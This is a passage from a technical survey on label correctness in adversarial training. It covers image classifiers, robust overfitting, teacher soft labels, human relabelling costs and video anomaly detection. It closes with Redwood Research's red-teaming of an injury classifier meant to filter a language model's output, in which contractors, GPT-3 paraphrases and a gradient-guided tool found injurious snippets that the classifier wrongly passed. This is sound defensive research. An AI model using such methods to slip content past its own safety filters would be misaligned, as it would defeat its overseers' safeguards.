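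Adversarial training makes the weak features useless, which leaves only the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses this sign alone is 90% accurate with or without the attack. To fool it, an attacker must push the strong feature past zero, which takes a change of more than 1. This makes the copied label wrong, because the strong feature is the one that people use. The ordinary classifier gives the strong feature no weight, so an attack on it at the same radius would leave that feature alone and would not make the copied label wrong.

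Addepalli and colleagues describe the attack on the robust classifier as changing the strong feature by 2α. With the numbers above, that is 0.06, too little to change the classifier's answer or the class. Their conclusion is right about the direction of the attack, but the class changes only at a radius above 1. The model also assumes that people judge the class by the strong feature. Someone who calculated the most probable class would not rely on it, because a flipped strong feature counts nine to one against the original class, while the weak features typically count about 65 million to one in its favour. Only tests on people can establish whether attacks on robust networks change what people see.

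### Pictures that fool people too

Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a frog that an attack on a robust network, at a radius of 16/255, has turned partly into a deer. They report that attacks on ordinary networks and attacks that search at random instead of following the gradient both leave the original class recognisable at this radius. Low-contrast objects changed class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with many low-contrast images, they put the limit for invisible changes at 4/255. They base these judgements on sample images and report no data on how people classify them.

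Bartoldson and colleagues report that, in a study by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), small perturbations to high-resolution ImageNet photographs fooled people, and did so more easily when they were made against a robust network. In an earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues, images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. With images made against robust networks, people may not find the right class even with extra time. Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of the change, not the largest change to any pixel, so their result does not give an error rate for the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255.

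Bartoldson and colleagues also applied the ten-step attack from their own training procedure, at 8/255, to a CIFAR-10 test image of a horse. To a person, the result could be a horse, a dog or something in between, but the copied label would still be "horse". They call this finding preliminary. One image is enough to prove that a training attack can produce such cases, but not to estimate how common they are.

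Addepalli and colleagues treat every change to a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 as label-preserving, which is hard to reconcile with that horse. Network strength may explain part of the disagreement. The networks Addepalli and colleagues trained classified between 51% and 58% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%. If attacks have to change an image's class more often to fool stronger networks, a radius that preserved labels in attacks on older networks may no longer do so.

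### Training examples that cross the oracle's boundary

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) splits the training objective according to the class the oracle assigns to the perturbed point. The useful part covers points that keep their original class, and the harmful part covers points that have crossed the oracle's boundary, which the paper compares to adding wrong labels to the training data. The paper writes the split with two separate maxima, whose sum can exceed the original loss, but the split is exact if both parts use the single point that the attack found.

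They argue that these harmful examples explain why clean accuracy falls sharply at large radii. Results from Addepalli and colleagues fit this explanation. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered a standard adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. But a larger radius makes the task harder even if every label is correct. Neither group counted the training examples that crossed the boundary, so we cannot tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from wrong labels.

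Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the label and weaken the perturbation. They multiply each pixel's change by a number between 0 and 1, which a second network computes from the image and the perturbation. They train this network to preserve the perturbation's effect on the classifier while keeping the classifier's loss against the original label low. The classifier thus stands in for the oracle. A low loss means the classifier still recognises the original class, but people might not.

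On CIFAR-10, one version of the method raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.2%. Accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose from 50.9% to 51.3%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The difference was greater on MNIST with a training radius of 0.4, where people in the earlier study had given many digits new labels. Standard adversarial training failed to reduce its loss there, while the calibrated version reached 95.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack at radius 0.3. However, wrong labels cannot be the whole reason for the failure, because a different adversarial training method without this correction also trained successfully at 0.4 and reached 91.6%.

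### Small shifts in the true class probabilities

Huang and colleagues treat the true label as a single class, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat it as a probability for each class, like the shares of people who would give each answer. An attack might move these shares from 100% horse to 90% horse and 10% dog. The program still assigns "horse" every time, so the assigned labels no longer match the true distribution.

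They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the class probabilities. For the horse it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. They prove that the average mismatch sets a minimum for the share of wrong labels:

share of wrong labels ≥ average mismatch − √( ln(2/s) / (2N) )

N is the number of training examples, and s is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The bound holds because the probability that two labels disagree is at least the distance between their distributions. The square root term accounts for random variation in a finite sample.

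Suppose an attack shifts the true distribution by 0.1 on each of 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and we want 95% confidence. Then s is 0.05, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, and the square root is about 0.006. At least 0.1 − 0.006, or about 9.4%, of the labels are therefore wrong, which is about 4,700 images. The shift of 0.1 is illustrative, because Dong and colleagues did not measure the average shift on real images.

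The copied labels are also "wrong" only in a weak sense. In the example, 90% of people would still give each image its original class, so no image has crossed the oracle's boundary. The copied label is the best single class for each image, and a randomly chosen person would disagree with it 10% of the time. Drawing each label at random in the proportions 90 to 10 would remove the mismatch and reduce the bound to zero, but a randomly chosen person would then disagree with the label 18% of the time. The real fault of the copied label is that it trains the model towards 100% confidence where 90% would be correct. Soft labels, which give each class a probability, could correct this, and Dong and colleagues use a model to produce them.

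### When the attack must shift the probabilities

The first bound takes the shift as given. Dong and colleagues also try to prove that attacks cause one. They begin with an attacker who knows the true class probabilities and takes a single step of size ε in the direction that lowers the probability of the labelled class fastest. Their main theorem is:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (m/L) − (ε²/4) · M − √( ln(2/s) / (2N) )

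Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the labelled class on the clean inputs. L limits how fast that class's probability can change, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability around the input. For small radii, the bound rises with the radius and with the ambiguity of the clean data.

If the clean inputs are wholly unambiguous, q is 1 and the first term is zero. The other terms are negative, so the theorem does not imply that any labels are wrong, although some perturbed images may still be mislabelled. This case includes the horse above, which started at 100%. Where the labelled class's probability is smooth and already at its highest possible value, its slope is zero, so a single-step attack on it has no direction to follow.

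The curvature condition is a more serious problem. To show that the slope of the probability at x is not zero, the proof compares x with the nearest point where the labelled class has probability 1, which is a peak and so has zero slope. If x is some distance from the peak and the slope changes by at least m per unit of distance between them, the slope at x cannot be zero. But the theorem requires m to be positive, which means that the probability curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and no surface curves upwards at a peak. The condition therefore cannot hold all the way from x to the peak.

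The argument would work for inputs close to a peak if the downward curvature had a positive minimum, m. But the curvature would have to be at least m in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, and many of those directions, such as a slight change in a corner of the background, probably don't affect the class. If the curvature is zero in even one direction, m is zero and the bound is vacuous.

The attack in the theorem lowers the true probability, but real attackers do not have the true probabilities, so they use the model's. On an ordinary network, an attack can lower the model's probability without changing what people see. Dong and colleagues connect the two probabilities by proving that the output of a sufficiently trained robust network is close to the true distribution around most training points. Their proof groups the training images into balls and compares the model's output with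 the average label in each ball. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the proof's limit on the error is below 1, the largest possible distance, only if the balls hold an average of at least 18 images.

CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this to work at the usual radius. Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, so a ball needs a radius of at least 0.106 to contain two classes, over three times the usual 0.031. In smaller balls, all the labels are the same, so their average shows no ambiguity. Larger balls increase another error term. The theorem therefore makes the mechanism plausible but gives no usable estimate of wrong labels for CIFAR-10.

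### Robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting, the rise of error on perturbed test inputs as adversarial training continues, which Rice and colleagues drew attention to in 2020. In a typical CIFAR-10 run by Dong and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.4% and had fallen to 41.4% after 160 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy on clean inputs rose from 82.7% to 84.9% over the same period. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.8% to 39.8%.

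Wrong labels could cause this because a network learns general patterns first and can fit labels that contradict those patterns only by memorising individual examples. But copied labels need not contradict each other. In the paper's simplest example, many identical images all become 10% ambiguous and keep the same label, so a model can fit them by giving the same answer every time, without memorising any of them. A contradiction arises only when, for example, a perturbed horse resembles images labelled "dog".

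To show that overfitting does not require an attack that changes during training, Dong and colleagues perturbed each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an attack on an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. At larger perturbation radii, such as 16/255, its test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise when they trained on the same number of unperturbed images.

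Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise, which is random and does not move an image towards another class. Even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the test error comparable, the network did not overfit, so difficult inputs alone are not enough to cause overfitting. But moving an image towards another class is not the only way an attack differs from noise. In the two-feature model, fixed perturbations can put the weak features on the wrong side while every label stays correct. A classifier trained on that data would learn the weak features backwards and fail on ordinary inputs. Dong and colleagues attacked a robust network, which makes this explanation less likely, but the noise experiment cannot rule it out because random noise does not put the weak features on the wrong side either.

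In further runs of adversarial training, overfitting grew with the perturbation radius and was weaker on high-quality data, as the theorem suggests. The radius test again used 5,000 images. For the quality test, the researchers ranked the training images by the probability that a group of adversarially trained networks assigned to the correct class, and kept the highest-ranked. A low probability may mean that an image is ambiguous to people, or only that it is difficult for the networks to classify, so the test cannot separate label noise from difficulty.

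In their longest runs, Dong and colleagues trained a fairly large network with a fixed learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment). Its robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A medium-sized network's error only fell and rose, while a small network's error fell throughout. In ordinary training, epoch-wise double descent often requires many wrong labels, so the resemblance supports the label-noise account, though other causes could produce the same curve. The timing also depends on the training schedule, because the second fall did not appear within 1,000 epochs when Dong and colleagues cut the learning rate in steps.

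### Wrong labels or hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute robust overfitting to networks memorising hard examples. They measure an example's difficulty by how often a network misclassifies it during training. They argue that an attack makes hard examples much harder and easy ones only slightly harder, and that the network can then fit the hard ones only by memorising their labels.

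They prove the first part for a linear classifier. Suppose it gives the correct class a score of 1 for a hard example and 5 for an easy one, and converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. For inputs of similar size, an example's effect on the parameters is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong class. This probability is 0.27 for the hard example and 0.007 for the easy one. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.018. These are increases of 0.23 and about 0.01, so the hard example's effect grows much more than the easy one's, even though both labels are correct.

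One experiment on CIFAR-10 tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. In adversarial training, after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. The effect grew with the perturbation radius. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only marginally. In a separate experiment, dropping hard examples after 100 epochs improved robust test accuracy, and the gain was larger than in ordinary training.

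This is good evidence that hard examples drive the late decline, but it does not rule out wrong labels, because the same images can be both hard and wrongly labelled. A bird that looks somewhat like a deer is hard to classify and easy to turn into a deer. Lee and colleagues describe hard examples as either atypical members of a class or data with corrupted labels. If wrong labels are concentrated among the hard images, dropping those images would remove many of the wrong labels too. Both explanations also predict more overfitting at larger radii and less on images that networks classify confidently.

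There are other explanations for overfitting in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues report that *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that networks can memorise adversarial examples even with random labels, and suggested that single-class labels themselves encourage overfitting. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2022), who try to prevent overfitting on examples with a small loss, which are usually the easy ones. Other methods average the parameters over time, or look for parameters at which small adjustments hardly change the loss. Dong and colleagues suggest that these methods work by suppressing label noise. That is possible, but none of the methods changes a label, so their success cannot identify the cause of overfitting.

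An experiment could separate wrong labels from hard examples by varying one while holding the other fixed. Researchers could freeze a set of perturbed training images, as Dong and colleagues did, and have several people classify each one. They could then train four networks and compare how much each overfits:

| Training data | If wrong labels are the cause | If memorising hard examples is the cause |
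|---|---|---|
| All images, copied labels | Overfits | Overfits |
| All images, people's most common label | Overfits much less | Still overfits |
| Copied labels, without the images that people relabelled | Overfits much less | Overfits less, if those images were hard |
| Copied labels, without equally many, equally hard images whose label people confirmed | Still overfits | Overfits less |

None of these studies ran this experiment. Each human label would have to be a single class, because soft labels make memorising harder whether or not they are accurate. Having ten people label each of 5,000 images would take 50,000 judgements. The experiment would test only labels that had become wrong outright. Detecting the effect of smaller shifts would take a further run, with labels that give the share of people who chose each class. The networks would also have to train on fixed images, whereas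 in real adversarial training each image changes whenever the model does.

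## Asking a model for the new label

People cannot label every image that adversarial training produces, but a trained network can label each one almost instantly. Researchers call the network that supplies the labels the teacher and the network that learns from them the student. The teacher can be a separate network or an earlier copy of the student, and training on its output is called distillation. The teacher's output assigns a probability to every class, so it can serve as a soft label.

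### Blending the teacher's output with the original label

Most methods keep some of the original label:

new label = λ · (teacher's output for the perturbed image) + (1 − λ) · (original label)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the original label is class one, which is (1, 0, 0) as a list of probabilities, and the teacher's output for the perturbed image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With λ at 0.5, the new label is the average of the two, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). With λ at 0, the new label is the copied label.

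A second setting, the temperature T, controls how confident the teacher's output is. The teacher computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a T above 1 before the conversion makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19).

Chen and colleagues (2021) used this blend against robust overfitting, with T fixed at 2 and λ at 0.5. Dong and colleagues use the same blend but choose both values automatically:

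1. Train a teacher of the same design as the student by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack the teacher on validation images, which it has not trained on.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between the blended output and the label of each validation image, for different values of T and λ.
4. Keep the values with the lowest average loss, and use them to label every perturbed image while training the student.

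Step 3 needs a substitute for the original label, because blending in the correct answer would always make λ = 0 look best. Dong and colleagues use the output of a network that has overfitted to the copied labels, usually the final version from a long run of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the procedure gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, which would turn the teacher output above into a label of about (0.62, 0.26, 0.12).

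Dong and colleagues use cross-entropy because its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. This works only if the validation labels are true for the perturbed images. They build the validation set by attacking clean images and don't mention relabelling the results, so the labels are presumably copied from the clean images. In that case, the procedure finds the settings that best predict the class before the attack, which may differ from the class the perturbed image shows.

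A model's label also mixes up the model's uncertainty about an image with ambiguity in the image itself. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gets about half of perturbed test images wrong, so a well-tuned teacher should be only about 50% confident on average. People might still recognise nearly all of those images. A label of 50% horse would then describe only the network's difficulty with the image. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that tuning improves the labels only on average over the training set and cannot correct individual labels.

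### When the blend can change the class

Dong and colleagues support the two settings with two theorems. As stated, the theorems say only that some temperature, and some weight, does at least as well as the unadjusted teacher. This is trivially true, since T = 1 and λ = 1 leave the teacher's output unchanged. The proofs establish something more useful:

- If the teacher's top class is correct, there is a temperature at which its soft label is at least as close to the true probabilities as the copied label is.
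- If the teacher's top class is wrong and the correct class has a true probability of at least one half, blending in some of the copied label brings the result at least as close to the truth as the teacher's output alone. The proof assumes that the copied label names the correct class.

Neither proof covers a perturbation that changes the true class but not the teacher's top prediction. Suppose an attacked image of a horse now looks 70% like a dog, but the teacher outputs 60% horse and 40% dog. Changing the temperature doesn't reorder the classes, so "horse" stays on top, and blending in the original label only adds to its weight.

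Even if the teacher gives the new class the highest probability, the blended label can still favour the original class. With λ at 0.8, the new class ranks first only if the teacher gives it over 0.25 more probability than the original class. With λ fixed at 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so blending can make the copied label less confident but can't replace it with another class.

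Dong and colleagues also tested the settings by blending each CIFAR-10 image with an image of another class and taking the blending proportions as the true probabilities. The best temperature for individual images was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best λ mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, which supports using one pair of values for the whole dataset. But the blended images were not attacks on the teacher. Attacks are designed to make a network err, so a teacher that labels blends well may do much worse on attacked images.

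### How much robust accuracy improves

The table shows the accuracy that Dong and colleagues report under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. The first figure in each pair is for the best version of the network saved during training, and the second is for the final version. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Copied labels | Fixed blend | Automatically chosen blend |
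|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.4 / 26.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2 / 15.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 18.4 |

The automatic blend almost eliminates robust overfitting. It improves the final networks by 3.0 to 7.4 percentage points but the best saved networks by only 1.1 to 1.7, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the late decline. A developer can avoid much of that decline by stopping early, but on CIFAR-10 the best saved network trained on copied labels had a lower clean accuracy (82.7%) than the automatic blend (84.3%).

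More accurate labels could explain these gains, but so could softer ones, which are harder to memorise. Label smoothing is a useful comparison because it softens every label by the same amount, whatever the image shows. Addepalli and colleagues found that adding it to their method raised one CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.0% to 26.8% and left a larger network's unchanged at 30.4%. Softening labels without adding information about the image can therefore help a little, but their training differs too much from that of Dong and colleagues to compare the gains directly.

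Other results also leave the cause open. When Dong and colleagues added a second, ordinarily trained teacher and averaged the student's parameters over time, the fixed blend did about as well as the automatic one on CIFAR-10 (49.9% and 50.1% for the final networks), but worse on SVHN (46.5% and 50.1%). If accurate labels were essential, the fixed blend, which was badly tuned, should have done worse on both datasets. A direct test would compare the teacher's labels with labels that people gave to the same perturbed images, and would include a control with equally soft labels whose remaining probability was spread at random.

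### Using the student's own predictions

Some forms of adversarial training use no separate teacher. TRADES, a common one, trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for the perturbed one. The target for the perturbed image is soft, but the network produces it from the clean image, so the perturbed image still inherits its label. The automatic blend of Dong and colleagues raised a TRADES network's best accuracy only from 48.50% to 48.75%.

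Addepalli and colleagues let the target depend on the perturbed image as well. They designed their method for a perturbation radius of 16/255, at which some CIFAR-10 images keep their class and others partly lose it. The radius grows during training. Up to 12/255, the target is the network's output for the clean image. Beyond that, training alternates between two kinds of step.

In one kind, the program attacks the image at a large radius and then pulls the perturbation back to the current, smaller radius. It trains the network on the nearer image with this target:

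target = α · (output for the clean image) + (1 − α) · (output for the more strongly perturbed image)

Suppose the output for a clean frog image is 90% frog and 10% deer, and the output for the strongly perturbed version is 20% frog and 80% deer. If α is 0.75, the target for the nearer image is 72.5% frog and 27.5% deer. This lets the network's output change as the frog becomes more like a deer.

In the other kind of step, the attack raises the loss while keeping a learned perceptual distance from the clean image small. Addepalli and colleagues assume that the resulting image keeps its class, so they again use the output for the clean image as the target. They found that this distance could separate images that kept their class from images that lost it if it was based on an adversarially trained network, but not if it was based on an ordinary network, as is usual. They compute it with a running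 average of the network in training.

To measure the effect of the mixed target, Addepalli and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the output for the strongly perturbed image. Compared with this version, the full method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.3% to 80.2% and accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255 from 50.6% to 51.4%. At 16/255, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 22.7%. The network could be following real changes of class, which would be an improvement, or making more mistakes, and a test scored against copied labels cannot distinguish the two. In the method's favour, its advantage over the leading earlier defence grew with image contrast, and they judged high-contrast images least likely to change class.

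The mixed target can include the network's mistakes, because the attack chooses the strongly perturbed image for which the network's prediction differs from the original label. Adding that prediction to the target is right only if the image has really become, say, a deer. Addepalli and colleagues limit the damage by using the mixture only at large radii and by increasing α during training, but they do not check the network's predictions against human labels.

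### Other methods that change labels

Bilateral adversarial training, which Wang and Zhang proposed in 2019, perturbs both the image and the label to raise the loss. The resulting soft label is not an estimate of what the image shows. Suppose the network's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the label is class one. Moving 0.1 of the label's weight to class two raises the loss by about 0.13, while moving it to class three raises it by about 0.19. A label attack that only maximises the loss therefore moves weight to the least plausible class, whereas the label for an ambiguous image needs more weight on the most plausible alternative.

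Helper-based adversarial training, a 2021 method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds examples by pushing each perturbation further in the same direction. A separate network, trained without adversarial examples, labels them. The method aims to stop the model being trained from keeping its original answer too far from the original input, so the labels can be useful even when people would disagree with them. Treating them as the true class is risky, because networks trained without adversarial examples are easy to fool.

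Pseudo-labelling solves a different problem, which is adversarial training's need for more data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato et al., 2019) use a classifier to label extra clean images. Each perturbed image is then given the label of its clean version, so a pseudo-label can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the attack changes the image.

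### When a teacher's labels are better than copied ones

A teacher's label should stay the same under changes that merely fool networks and should change when people would see a different class. These demands conflict in existing networks. Attacks easily fool an ordinary network, while an adversarially trained one may keep its old label when the class has really changed, as the altered MNIST digits showed. If training has made the student too invariant, a teacher trained the same way will probably have the same fault and pass it on through its labels.

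A simple count shows how good a teacher must be to replace copied labels outright. Let r be the share of perturbed images whose class has really changed. Copied labels are wrong on exactly those images. Let a be the share of unchanged images that the teacher mislabels, and b the share of changed images for which it fails to give the new class. The teacher's total error is (1 − r) · a + r · b, which is lower than r only if:

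(1 − r) · a < r · (1 − b)

If 5% of the images have changed class and the teacher recognises half of those, it must mislabel fewer than 2.6% of the unchanged images to be worth using. A robust CIFAR-10 network under direct attack is wrong far more often than that. An ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy would also be too inaccurate, even if the attack had no effect on it.

A teacher is more likely to beat the copied labels where class changes are common. In Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST test at radius 0.4, about 37% of the digits had changed class, and the undefended network recognised 51% of the changes. By the same formula, it would beat the copied labels if it mislabelled fewer than 30% of the unchanged digits. For the two robust networks, which recognised far fewer of the changes, the limits would be about 9% and 5%. An undefended teacher would mislabel more of the unchanged images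 in adversarial training, because those images are attacks on a classifier and the digits in this test were not.

Using two teachers can help if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each mislabels 5% of the unchanged images and recognises half of the changed ones. The program replaces a copied label only when both teachers give the same new class. If their mistakes are independent, they wrongly replace at most 0.25% of the correct labels and fix a quarter of the wrong ones. If 5% of the copied labels were wrong, the total error falls from 5% to about 4%. If the teachers always make the same mistakes, the second one adds nothing and the total error rises to 7.25%.

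A teacher may not be independent of the student even if their designs or training data differ, because adversarial examples can carry over from one network to another. Researchers could check for independence by attacking the student, having people label a sample of the attacked images, and counting the teacher's errors. If the teacher mislabels attacked images that kept their class no more often than it mislabels clean images, the attack has not carried over. Researchers would also need to check that the teacher correctly labels the images whose class did change.

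### Wrong model labels in video

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial training with model-supplied labels on surveillance video. The task is to find the frames that show an unusual event, such as a fight or a road accident, but the training labels indicate only whether a video contains one. The researchers trained a model on these video labels and used it to label short segments of the abnormal videos. They then trained adversarially on the segment labels, with a radius of 0.5/255. As in other pseudo-labelling, the model labels the clean video and the perturbed version gets the same label.

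Nafez and colleagues argue that adversarial training amplifies the errors in these labels. If the model has labelled a segment showing a real fight as normal, the attack raises the loss against "normal" by altering the segment so that the network scores it as more abnormal. Training then pushes the network to classify the altered segment as normal. They do not measure this amplification directly, but some of their experiments are relevant to it.

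In one, they added synthetic anomalies with exact labels, made by distorting a moving region in normal videos. The table gives scores on the abnormal videos of three datasets, with and without an attack. Each score is the percentage probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal frame above a normal one, so guessing would score 50.

| Training data | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
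| Model labels only | 52.6 / 7.1 | 60.7 / 15.4 | 60.9 / 21.7 |
| Model labels and synthetic anomalies | 50.9 / 30.0 | 60.1 / 53.4 | 64.4 / 60.2 |

The synthetic anomalies hardly changed the clean scores but greatly improved the scores under attack. This fits the argument about amplification. However, the synthetic videos also added new kinds of examples, which could help even if the model's labels were perfect.

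A second experiment varied the threshold above which the model labels a segment abnormal. On the abnormal videos of the ShanghaiTech dataset, the clean score stayed between 59.6 and 65.6 as the threshold moved between 0.3 and 0.7, while the score under attack ranged from 21.7 to 61.9. The choice of labels therefore mattered more under attack on these videos. On the whole test set, which includes normal videos, the score under attack stayed between 87.1 and 89.3.

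ShanghaiTech also has true labels for its training frames, so Nafez and colleagues could train on those instead. On abnormal videos, this gave 71.6 without an attack and 67.2 with one, compared with 62.3 and 61.9 for model labels plus synthetic anomalies. True labels helped more without an attack (9.3 points) than with one (5.3 points). Adversarial training therefore did not make the remaining label errors more harmful here, although the synthetic anomalies may have prevented that.

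True labels did not make training work at larger radii. When the training radius increased from 0.5/255 to 1/255, the score on the whole test set fell from 95.4 to 68.1 without an attack and from 90.1 to 26.1 with one. Changes of 1/255 are very unlikely to hide or create a fight, so wrong labels can hardly explain this failure.

Vision-language models, which connect images with text, have learned from much broader data, but that alone does not make them reliable oracles for perturbed images. Nafez and colleagues attacked two video systems built on such models, Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, by pushing them towards a false description of each video. On ShanghaiTech, Holmes-VAU's score fell from 95.6 to 16.0 and LAVAD's from 91.0 to 21.4. These attacks targeted the systems directly, whereas adversarial training attacks the student, so a vision-language teacher could do better than these figures suggest.

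### Recovering the label from before the attack

In related work, researchers try to recover the correct class of an attacked input without the original. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, do this by attacking the input again. Their example is a self-driving car that detects tampering with a road sign but still has to determine whether it is a stop sign.

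Many attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the attacked image lies just past the boundary of its original class. The method starts from an input that a separate detector has flagged as adversarial. It changes the input to lower the classifier's confidence in its current answer until the answer changes, then returns the new answer. In a two-class linear example, suppose scores above zero mean "stop sign" and an attack has lowered a sign's score from +0.5 to −0.1. A second attack, this time against the current answer, raises the score, and the answer returns to "stop sign" once the score passes zero. With many classes, the second attack may move the input into a third class instead.

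Morimoto and colleagues tested three versions of the method against seven kinds of attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 attacked images for each combination of attack and dataset. The method recovered the original class in 91% to 100% of cases. They included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. They expect recovery to be harder when an attack has moved the input far past the boundary. Projected gradient descent can do this because it keeps raising the loss after the classifier's answer has changed.

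The method recovers the label that the image had before the attack. This is useful for a deployed system, which does not have the original image, but it cannot correct labels in adversarial training, where the program already has the original label. If the perturbation has really turned one sign into another, that label is wrong for the new image, and the method would return the same wrong label when it succeeds.

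## Asking people or an exact rule for the new label

Where models label unreliably, a developer can get labels from the oracle itself, by asking people or, for some tasks, by running a program that applies an exact rule. Both methods can correct labels that are wrong when copied from the original input. Tasks with an exact rule also give some idea of how hard robustness is to achieve once the labels are right.

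### When people cannot answer the question

In a discouraging early experiment from 1992, Baum and Lang let a learning algorithm decide what to ask people. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes it in detail. The task was to separate images of two digits, such as 5 and 7, with a linear classifier. The algorithm took one image of each digit and looked for the point between them where one digit turned into the other. In the original design, a program would show a person the image halfway between the two, ask for its label, and keep halving the remaining distance. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes with a rapid series of such images, so they instead let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one at the edge of recognisability.

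The resulting classifier did worse than three methods that learned from ordinary labelled digits. It even did worse than a baseline that used no queries and put the boundary midway between the two images, perpendicular to the line joining them. Baum and Lang suggested that the question was beyond human competence. Gourdeau and colleagues give the usual summary, that characters composed by the algorithm often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

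Many researchers concluded that such queries are useless in practice. Bary disagrees, because finding the exact boundary between two digits is a strange task, other questions would suit people better, and the algorithm made no use of additional ordinary examples. Bary favours local queries, an idea from Awasthi and colleagues (2012), in which an algorithm may ask only about inputs close to real examples. In Bary's experiment on the sentiment of tweets, crowd workers gave extra information in a similar way, and the classifier did better with fewer examples.

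A CIFAR-10 image perturbed by 8/255 is a local query in this sense. It still looks like a photograph, and people can probably label most such images easily. But a new label is useful only if it differs from the copied one, and people often find it hard to label images that have changed class or nearly have, as with the altered MNIST digits on which they reached no consensus.

### The cost of labelling every perturbation

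Adversarial training perturbs each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images again in every pass through the data. Suppose a run lasts 160 passes, three people label each perturbed image, each judgement takes three seconds, and the work costs $15 an hour:

- 50,000 images × 160 passes = 8 million perturbed images
- 8 million images × 3 people = 24 million judgements
- 24 million judgements × 3 seconds = 72 million seconds, or 20,000 hours
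- 20,000 hours × $15 = $300,000

A large company could pay this for one network, but researchers usually train many networks to compare methods. This price covers labelling only the final perturbed image. If the attack also needed a correct label after each of its ten steps, the cost would be $3 million. Labelling would also delay training, because the program cannot perturb the next batch until it has updated the model on the current one. With 128 images per batch, a run has about 62,600 batches. Twenty people working in parallel would need about a minute per batch, so the run would take 43 days of round-the-clock labelling.

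People make mistakes too, so the earlier condition for replacing copied labels with a teacher's also applies to them. Suppose 2% of the perturbed images have changed class and a person labels 80% of those correctly. Relabelling everything then reduces the number of wrong labels only if the person mislabels fewer than about 1.6% of the unchanged images. This is why the estimate includes the cost of three judgements per image.

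Labelling a random sample is much cheaper. Labelling one in every hundred perturbed images would take about 200 hours and cost $3,000. This would show how often an attack changes an image's class during training, which the CIFAR-10 studies described earlier did not measure, but it would not correct the labels of the other images.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people find the adversarial examples as well as label them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise injuries in stories. Each input was a snippet with three sentences of a story followed by a fourth, which a language model wrote in the initial data. The classifier had to decide whether the last sentence introduced a new injury to a person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or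 revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries. The researchers planned to use the classifier to filter the language model's output, so they most wanted to avoid passing an injurious sentence as safe.

They set no radius. An attacker could write any text, and people labelled the results afresh. The project began with 166,210 snippets, of which 10% were injurious, and went through three rounds of attack:

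1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe, which gave 12,514 training examples.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a software tool, which gave 4,904 training examples.

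After each round, people labelled the new snippets and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. In the third round, a tool used the gradient to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The attack was partly automatic, but a person made sure the text still described an injury.

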